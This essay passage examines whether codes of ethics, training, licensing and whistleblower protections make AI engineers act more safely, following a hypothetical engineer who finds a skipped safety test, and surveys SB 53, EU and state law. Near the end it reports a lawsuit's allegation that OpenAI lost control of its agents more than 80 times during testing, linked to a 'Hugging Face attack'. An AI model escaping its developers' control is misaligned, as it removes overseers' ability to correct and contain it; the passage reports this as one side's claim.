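The most direct test of a computing code of ethics is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018). They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40, with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer, then read 11 short scenarios. Most of these came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, such as whether to report a problem or how much data to collect about users. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

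The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest, 29 students and 49 professionals, that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The researchers also tracked the students' reading, and excluding the two who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page didn't change the result.

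One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an inspection. According to the published counts, 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write software that cheats a test, including 43% of those who had just seen the code of ethics and 38% of those who hadn't.

The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is stronger than the data justify. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a gap of nearly 20 percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect. In the scenario about reporting, 74% of everyone who saw the code chose the more popular action, compared with 62% of those who did not. The experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

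The control group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the study tested what the ACM code adds to a general reminder. It may not add much for people who already agree with it. Of the 105 professionals, 100 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for an organisation's success. The code also includes a duty to avoid harm but describes few specific harms. A description of how thieves hide instructions in emails might have more effect on Mara, because she could learn something from it.

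The experiment's main limitation is that participants only said what they would do at an imaginary company, so none of them could lose a job, a licence or a customer's money. The result is therefore decent evidence that reminding developers of a code has little effect, but almost no evidence about the effect of a code that a board enforces.

Earlier studies of codes of ethics in other occupations had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, who found that codes did little to stop information systems workers from misusing computers, and that a habit of denying responsibility mattered more. That habit could be a problem at AI companies too, since an engineer can agree with everything in a code of ethics and still think safety is another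 team's job.

### Stories about harm

After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students and one professional mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 students said they would have written the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 students did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting developers' decisions with newsworthy disasters might work better than a code.

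Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a short review titled *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, points out that 19 students is a small sample for that conclusion. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which students knew the story. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, and those who recognised the scandal may simply have known which answer looked bad.

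Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tested whether reading stories helps people who work on AI to foresee harms. They recruited 29 practitioners and tried to avoid enthusiasts for responsible AI (RAI), who tend to volunteer for such studies. Each participant first listed harms that their project might cause. They then read AI-written stories about the project and listed harms of a different type. Some participants read ordinary stories, while others read stories designed to be surprising, severe and concrete. In one example, a company's maintenance software puts off repairing the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

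| | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first list, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second list, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm on second list | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, dismissed responsible AI at first, saying that biased software for predicting reoffending had nothing to do with their field. They spent two minutes on the first list and found no harms. After reading the surprising stories, they accepted that a model could work badly on code that wasn't written in English. Famous scandals may therefore have less effect than McNamara and colleagues hoped, because engineers have heard them many times and think they concern somebody else's product. A story about an emptied bank account would probably interest Mara more than one about diesel cars.

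Listing a harm doesn't prevent it, however. Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read the surprising stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on training data, but people who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply. The stories were fictional and some were far-fetched, so an engineer who takes them too seriously could spend time on accidents that are unlikely to happen.

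These practitioners did their own thinking about their projects, which engineers may do less as they delegate more work to AI. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) lists as an open question whether developers who rely on coding agents become less likely to notice ethical issues.

### Courses and exams

Medicine has much better evidence about training. *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a 2021 Cochrane review, covered 215 randomised trials with more than 28,000 health professionals. Compared with doing nothing, courses and workshops increased the share of professionals following a recommended practice by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The gain was four points or less in half of these comparisons.

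Patients benefited less. In comparisons that counted patients with good outcomes, the average gain was 3.3 points, but the median was only 0.1, so about half found practically no improvement. The reviewers have moderate confidence in these results and think more trials comparing courses with no course are unlikely to change them.

A seven-point gain is worth having if courses are cheap and the hazard is serious. The ACM experiment would very probably have missed an effect of that size, so the two results are compatible.

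The reviewers also looked at which courses worked best. Meetings seemed to do better when they were shorter, covered simple behaviours or were taught by respected colleagues. Feedback and comparison with peers may also help. These patterns come from comparing different trials, so they are less reliable than the main result, but they suggest that a licensing board shouldn't just count hours of attendance. A half-hour session on five attacks to try before every launch might change what Mara does more than a two-day course on AI risk.

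Most of the trials offered professionals a course rather than requiring them to attend one. People who must attend to keep their licence might pay less attention and learn less. The courses also had definite recommendations to teach. AI safety has these for basic testing but not for verifying a model's aims.

An exam can affect conduct too. In 2010 the exam for American investment advisers changed to cover less on rules and ethics and more technical material. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location and year, and found that those who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

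Both groups had passed a qualifying exam and worked for the same firms, so a difference in penalties doesn't easily explain the result. Kowaleski and colleagues think the exam affected what conduct advisers considered acceptable as well as which rules they knew. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder. The study is the best evidence here that training can change professional identity, and it measured what people did at work rather than what they said they would do.

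But advisers who cheat their clients usually know it, while an engineer can miss an attack without doing anything she thinks is wrong. An ethics exam might therefore stop Mara from dropping the confirmation step to improve a demonstration, but it wouldn't help her learn about an attack published last week.

### Licences and quality

Much of the evidence on occupational licences is discouraging. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied more than a million requests for work such as painting and plumbing on an American website in 2015. They scored each state's rules for each trade by the fees, exams and training they required. Oregon's rules for painting contractors, who had to pay $385, take 16 hours of classes and pass an exam, had an average score. Massachusetts's rules, which only required painting contractors to pay $250, scored one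 standard deviation lower.

When licensing rules were one standard deviation stricter, customers got 2.4% fewer quotes, and quoted prices were 3.2% higher. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, the final price was 17.3% higher. Yet customers were no more likely to give five stars or use the website again. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in the journal version.

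Customers can see whether a wall is badly painted, but they may not discover dangerous wiring until it catches fire years later. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings probably miss defects like that, and that their data may have been too limited to detect very rare but serious mistakes. Mara's customers might likewise give the email model five stars until a thief used it. A licence for AI engineers would be meant to prevent failures like these.

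Other research mostly finds no clear improvement in quality from licensing either. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that criticises licensing, quotes an Obama administration report in which stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies. American Experiment, a conservative think tank, describes a study by Bowblis and Smith that found no significant improvement in nursing homes when more of the staff were licensed.

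The strongest evidence in favour comes from midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require licences for midwives. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 births early in that period, so this would mean roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. Deaths from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall along with the new laws, which suggests that a general improvement in hygiene was not the cause.

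Midwifery was unusually well suited to licensing. Most women gave birth at home, with one attendant solely responsible. The leading cause of maternal death was childbed fever, an infection that midwives could help prevent by washing their hands. Mara shares responsibility with dozens of colleagues, and a licence for her alone wouldn't stop one of them from retraining the model after her tests.

AI engineering also resembles midwifery more than house painting in that AI engineers don't have a licence yet. Most of these midwives had not been regulated before, whereas many modern studies measure what happens when a state tightens existing rules. Anderson and colleagues point out that introducing the first licence could have quite a different effect. Even a basic requirement for AI engineers to know and apply settled practices might therefore achieve more than the studies of contractors suggest.

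By 1900 most states required doctors to have licences, but studies from the period found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Doctors may have taken on more of the difficult births, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from other patients. Licensing AI engineers without requiring the right precautions could likewise give the public confidence in engineers who were no safer than unlicensed ones.

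### Refusing an order

The table shows what each of these studies measured and how the duty or training might have worked.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Mechanism tested |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | Choices in imaginary scenarios | Knowledge of a code, perhaps identity |
| Nahar and colleagues | Time spent and harms listed | Knowledge of possible harms |
| Cochrane | Professional practice and patients' health | Mainly knowledge |
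| Kowaleski and colleagues | Misconduct by advisers | Identity, with some knowledge |
| Farronato and colleagues | Prices, ratings and repeat custom | Knowledge and fear of sanction, combined |
| Anderson and colleagues | Deaths of mothers and infants | Knowledge and fear of sanction, combined |

The licensing studies can't separate the effect of training from the effects of fear or of keeping unqualified people out. None of the studies tests Sharma's main argument for licences, that they would help an engineer refuse an unsafe order. A midwife at a home birth had no manager telling her to hurry, and participants in the ACM experiment could refuse anything without consequences. To test the argument, researchers would have to compare how licensed and unlicensed engineers responded to similar orders.

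The evidence so far comes from individual cases. At Volkswagen, software engineers objected to managers about the devices that cheated emissions tests but didn't report them to the authorities. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion, and researchers estimated that the extra pollution had caused 59 early deaths in the United States. A licence might have given the engineers a stronger reason to refuse, since licences most help people who already know that an order is wrong and want to resist it.

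Laws that penalise companies may also help engineers be heard. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that ranked practitioners' concerns about AI, and privacy came first in all of them. European practitioners often said they had learned about privacy from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which regulators can impose large fines on companies. If Mara's manager worries about a fine for a particular hazard, he has a reason to listen when she mentions it, even if she has little power.

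### Paperwork and hidden mistakes

Fear can also make people protect themselves instead of the public. A 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues covered 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they sometimes practised defensive medicine, such as ordering tests that patients didn't need. Doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to exaggerate, but the figure is too high to dismiss.

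In AI, self-protection is most likely to take the form of paperwork. Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to consider harms. One team filled in the assessment forms only after the work, to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Deng and colleagues found a similar problem in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, where companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. An inspector who checked only whether the forms existed would have missed these problems.

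Records are still worth keeping. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, some practitioners kept databases of user-reported failures, and for some, good documentation counted towards their performance targets. But a record helps only if someone uses it. A note of which version Mara tested could have prevented the theft if the colleague who retrained the model had read it.

Hidden mistakes are more dangerous than useless forms. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected well-run teams of nurses to make fewer drug errors, but the better teams had higher recorded error rates. This was probably because their members were more willing to admit mistakes, while nurses elsewhere feared blame and kept quiet. The sample is small, but it shows why a board can't judge engineers by counting the errors they report, since the engineer with the cleanest record may be hiding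 the most.

Denmark dealt with this problem in aviation through a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, promised them confidentiality, and protected them from punishment for the mistakes they reported, with exceptions such as gross negligence. They could be fined for failing to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers had clearly been seeing many incidents that nobody recorded, though the new obligation may account for some of the increase. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer.

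Suppose Mara realises the day after launch that she tested an old version of the email model. If she could lose her licence for admitting this, she might say nothing and hope no thief notices. Under a rule like Denmark's, she would be punished only if she hid the mistake. A board could still suspend an engineer who never tested her model, but it should not punish one who tested it, made a mistake and told her company the next morning.

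## Whether an engineer who finds a hazard can report it safely

An engineer who admits her own mistake mainly needs an employer that doesn't punish honesty. Reporting somebody else's mistake is riskier, especially if fixing it would delay a launch.

Suppose Mara's company trains the large model that her email product runs on. The company promises in its published safety framework to test every new version of the model for hacking ability before release. Nine days before a release, Mara looks up the result. Someone has marked the test as passed, but she sees in the logs that the team ran it only on an earlier version.

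### From a manager to the public

Mara would normally ask her manager first. A colleague may have rerun the test and saved the result elsewhere, and her manager could find that out in an afternoon. But if skipping the test was his decision, asking him gives him nine days to alter the logs.

If Mara's manager does nothing, she can use an internal channel, such as an ethics hotline, a safety committee or the board of directors. The people there have more authority than he does and probably had less to do with the decision. Some channels accept anonymous reports, though that won't hide her if only three people opened the logs that week.

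A regulator can demand documents, question executives and seek a fine without publishing the company's secrets, but the agency may need months to find someone who understands the report. The engineer can also tell the public, through a journalist or in her own post. Public anger might stop a release within days, but she can't take back what she has published, and she may have broken a confidentiality agreement.

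The company has less influence over regulators and journalists than over Mara's manager, but these outsiders also know much less about the model. If she goes to them too early, she may cause a scandal over a misfiled test result.

### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George developed the best-known test of when an engineer may go public and when she must around 1980, while writing about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. In his view, an engineer may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then tried everything else inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

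She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold. She needs documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial person that she is right, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, so that the chance of success is worth the risk to herself. De George didn't think morality required engineers to be heroes, and he concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public about the Pinto.

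This test is hard to apply to Mara's case because she knows only that nobody checked the new version, which may be harmless. If the earlier version came close to the company's limit for hacking ability, she can reasonably fear serious harm. If it scored far below the limit, she probably can't. The logs would convince anyone that the team skipped the check, but not that the model can break into a bank. Nine days may also be too short to try every internal channel.

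So De George might permit her to go public once she had tried the internal channels, but he probably wouldn't require it. Under his criteria, engineers have a duty to disclose only the dangers they can document, which unfortunately lets a company keep them free of that duty by not running the test.

### Davis and complicity

In his 1996 article *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis criticised the idea that the duty to blow the whistle is based on preventing harm. He pointed out that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm and usually suffer for trying, so such a duty would hardly ever apply to them. It also couldn't explain why Roger Boisjoly was right to testify about the O-rings after the *Challenger* accident, when it was too late to save the crew.

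Davis based the duty on complicity instead. An engineer must disclose what she learned through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily if she believes that the organisation, though otherwise legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. If Boisjoly had kept quiet, his work would have contributed to a false account of why the shuttle broke up.

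Mara's product will bring the model to customers, and she wrote in her launch report that the model had passed the company's tests. If she stays silent, her work will help mislead those customers, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If nobody inside the company will correct the record, Davis would require her to speak even if she had little hope of stopping the release. She could meet this duty by telling a regulator, because Davis allowed disclosure to a suitable representative of the public.

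His account works poorly for bystanders. An accountant who came across the same logs while checking invoices would have no duty under it, because her work has nothing to do with the release. De George's test handles her case better, because she would know as much as Mara and the customers would be in the same danger.

De George thinks a law that protects Mara makes it more likely that she has a duty to report, since she has that duty only if the chance of success is worth the risk to her, whereas Davis thinks she has the duty anyway and the law reduces the harm she might suffer for fulfilling it.

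### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on whistleblowing at AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had identified whistleblower protection as a key way to learn what AI companies don't disclose. According to National Law Review, the law applies to developers that have trained or are training a "frontier model", and adds requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

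LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it. Reports about dangers that break no law are protected only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Mara is fairly well placed to report the skipped test. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a promised test is plausibly a violation. She doesn't need to be a covered employee to report it. If the framework had never mentioned the test, skipping it would have been lawful. She would then have to show that her job made her a covered employee, a term LawAI finds ambiguous. A lawyer could argue that someone who tests an email product for theft isn't responsible for critical safety incidents.

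Late amendments to the bill probably reduced the number of employees the law protects. The law defines covered employees by their responsibility for critical safety incidents, and a California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

This part of SB 53 also requires the danger to be catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The flaw that lets one attack in fifty through the email model might cost customers $2 million a year, which is a serious harm to them but only 1/500 of the damage threshold.

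A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. The list doesn't include journalists or the state's emergency office, although SB 53 also told that office to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents (California Legislature, 2025). An engineer worried about a danger that breaks no law should therefore write to the Attorney General rather than use the public reporting form.

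Large developers must also offer anonymous internal reporting channels, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The statute requires them to send monthly updates to anyone who uses one. These updates may be important because without them, an engineer can't tell whether the company is investigating her report or has discarded it.

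If a company punishes a covered employee, she first has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. Without such a rule, retaliation is very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

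### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a much wider group of people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may go to a regulator without telling the company first.

The directive covers more dangers than it seems to, though not every lawful one. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a dangerous model without checking it may well be a breach. In Europe, Mara might be able to report the skipped test even if her company had never promised to run it.

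The directive also protects a person who goes public if she first reported to a regulator and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that a regulator would probably fail to deal with the problem. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that the punishment had nothing to do with her report.

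These rights depend on each member state's law, and an engineer in San Francisco can't count on them. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Mara could use it to report a model sold in Europe to European officials, but if her company found out and fired her, she would probably have to rely on American law.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Most American states protect only people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. Its labour law protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. Illinois adopted a similar standard in January 2025. Neither state requires the danger to be catastrophic, so an engineer there would be more likely than Mara to be protected for reporting the email flaw.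 A court might still decide that stolen money isn't a danger to public health or safety.

Both states have also passed laws regulating large AI developers, which take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois law is similar and will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. These laws indirectly help whistleblowers, because an engineer who reveals that a company hid an incident it had to report is reporting a legal violation, which ordinary whistleblower law is much more likely to cover.

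Congress has not yet passed a national law to protect AI whistleblowers. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office. An employee whose company retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court, where she could win back her job and twice her lost pay, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Companies couldn't require employees to waive these rights.

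In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By August the proposal had still not come to a vote. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

| Law | Who can report | Dangers that break no law | Status |
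|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees; only risk staff for lawful dangers | Catastrophic risks only | In force |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Partly, if the conduct defeats the purpose of a rule | In force for the AI Act |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
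| Illinois whistleblower law | Employees | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
| Proposed federal law | Current and former employees; also contractors in the defence bill version | Substantial and specific dangers, including to national security | Not passed by August 2026 |

### Who would have the duty without the protection

A personal duty to report would apply to every AI engineer, but the laws protect far fewer people. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who adds a small model to hospital software, although that model could hurt patients. A contractor who cleans training data may be the first to notice something wrong with it, but SB 53 was written for employees. People who work on open-source models in their spare time have no employer who could retaliate against them, but they could still be sued for publishing somebody's secrets.

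Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill could fail to protect outside evaluators whom a company hires to test its most advanced models. It would be strange to deny them this protection, since their job is to find hazards. The bill might also leave out employees who report violations of a state AI law such as SB 53.

Legal protection can also come too late. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing her job to find another employer or leave the country. Even if she eventually won a lawsuit, she might have had to leave before it was decided.

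The Institution of Civil Engineers avoids this unfairness by not requiring unprotected members to report. Under the same rule for AI engineers, Mara would have to report the skipped test to the authorities but might have no duty to tell them about the email flaw. The customers who could lose their savings would have good reason to object. But unless lawmakers extend the protection to cover reports of such flaws, Mara would bear the consequences of making one.

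### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) examines what happened to whistleblowers in other industries. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent about an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

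| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower was an insider | 90–93% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Someone retaliated | 57–67% |
| The employer fired them unjustly | 20–30% |
| Their career suffered | 43–57% |
| Their career benefited | 17–30% |
| They received death threats | 13–23% |

Most of the figures are ranges because the sources were sometimes inconclusive. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

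Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and about as many had feared retaliation. A law against retaliation doesn't address that doubt. Someone also has to read the reports and respond, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year.

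A list of famous whistleblowers can overstate Mara's risk of retaliation because it leaves out engineers whose companies quietly fixed the problem. Suppose 1,000 engineers each report a hazard. Companies fix 900 of the hazards and punish 18 of the engineers who reported them. The other 100 engineers have to go outside their companies, which punish 42 of them. Twenty of those 100 become famous, including 12 who were punished. The retaliation rate would be 60% among the famous whistleblowers but 6% among all 1,000 engineers.

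But the lists also leave out people whose companies fired them before anyone listened, and people who were too frightened to report anything. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful cases and that famous cases probably involve less anonymity than usual. A fifth of their cases came from intelligence work, where a leaker can go to prison. Even with a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. The study is good evidence that reporting can ruin a career, but it doesn't reliably show how often that happens.

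Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money, but in the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to only 47 people. An engineer who holds many company shares would give up a fairly certain fortune for a small chance of a reward.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

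When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that the public depended on insiders because governments had little oversight of AI companies, and that confidentiality agreements kept those insiders quiet. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, because many of the risks they feared didn't involve breaking the law.

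VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* reported that the "right to warn" letter asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent body, and let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets were protected. They also wouldn't punish employees who published confidential information about risks after those routes had failed.

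Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories called the company reckless without giving many details, much the same complaint Jacob Coxon got two years later. That is a little unfair, because they were protesting against agreements that forbade them to give details. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

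Companies have since done some of what the letter asked. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic and G42 accept anonymous reports, and California now requires large developers to do so. Companies have done much less to adopt the last principle. A company that accepted it would have to let an employee decide when the other ways of reporting had failed and then publish the company's secrets.

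### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

An engineer can also get into trouble for talking to someone who is neither a colleague nor a regulator. In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR.

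OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns. A research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI hasn't published details of what the three did.

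The researchers gave their side in a public letter and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it didn't say which conversation it objected to. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said senior staff knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

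In Wang's case, OpenAI told her that she had read an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They write that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny that any of them leaked a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, and say the story damaged their own work.

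Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. A researcher could have followed the usual practice in good faith, and a manager could later have decided that the same conduct broke the rules. But OpenAI has seen evidence that the public hasn't, and the researchers have an interest in protecting their reputations. METR might know more about Korbak's conversations, but it declined to comment.

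Something similar may have happened in 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *OpenAI #8* discusses his account, in which the company objected to a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. He thought he had removed the sensitive parts, but the company disagreed.

Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and by his own account he wasn't blowing the whistle. SB 53 lists the people to whom a covered employee can safely report a danger, but METR's staff don't fit that list because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. If Korbak had told METR that OpenAI was withholding something important, he might have had less protection than if he had gone straight to the Attorney General.

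That is bad for safety, because outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to ask for. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had limited the period that METR and Redwood Research could examine, and whether it had denied them any information they requested. Evaluators can't request a log they don't know exists, and the next employee with Korbak's job may now hesitate to tell them about one.

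The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators regular access, and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was entirely right to fire the researchers, because engineers need to know the rules before they work with evaluators.

### Secrets worth keeping

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. If Mara published the old hacking results, she might show criminals which attacks the model is good at. Logs can contain customers' private emails, and details of a company's security could help someone steal the model. An evaluator's access also depends on trust, because a company that expects everything it shows METR to be published will show METR as little as it can.

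These are much better reasons for limiting what Mara tells the public than for limiting what she tells a regulator. American law already makes this distinction for trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade secret liability when they give a secret, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The exception doesn't cover giving it to a journalist, and it may not cover reporting a danger that breaks no law.

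Secrecy also makes it easier to hide harm. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that outsiders often can't examine biased systems because companies own the code. Courts have refused to let defendants see the code of software that produced the evidence against them. Katyal regards whistleblowers as one way around this secrecy, and cites Christopher Wylie, who risked being sued for breaking his confidentiality agreements when he revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had used millions of Facebook profiles.

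Even a regulator with legal powers may need an insider's help. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, an employee who told the Attorney General which records to demand could save investigators months.

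Mara could do this without revealing much. She could tell the regulator which test the team had skipped, which version of the model it was about to release and where the company kept the logs. If the regulator did nothing and she decided to go public, she could say that her company had broken its promise to test the model, without saying what the earlier version had hacked.
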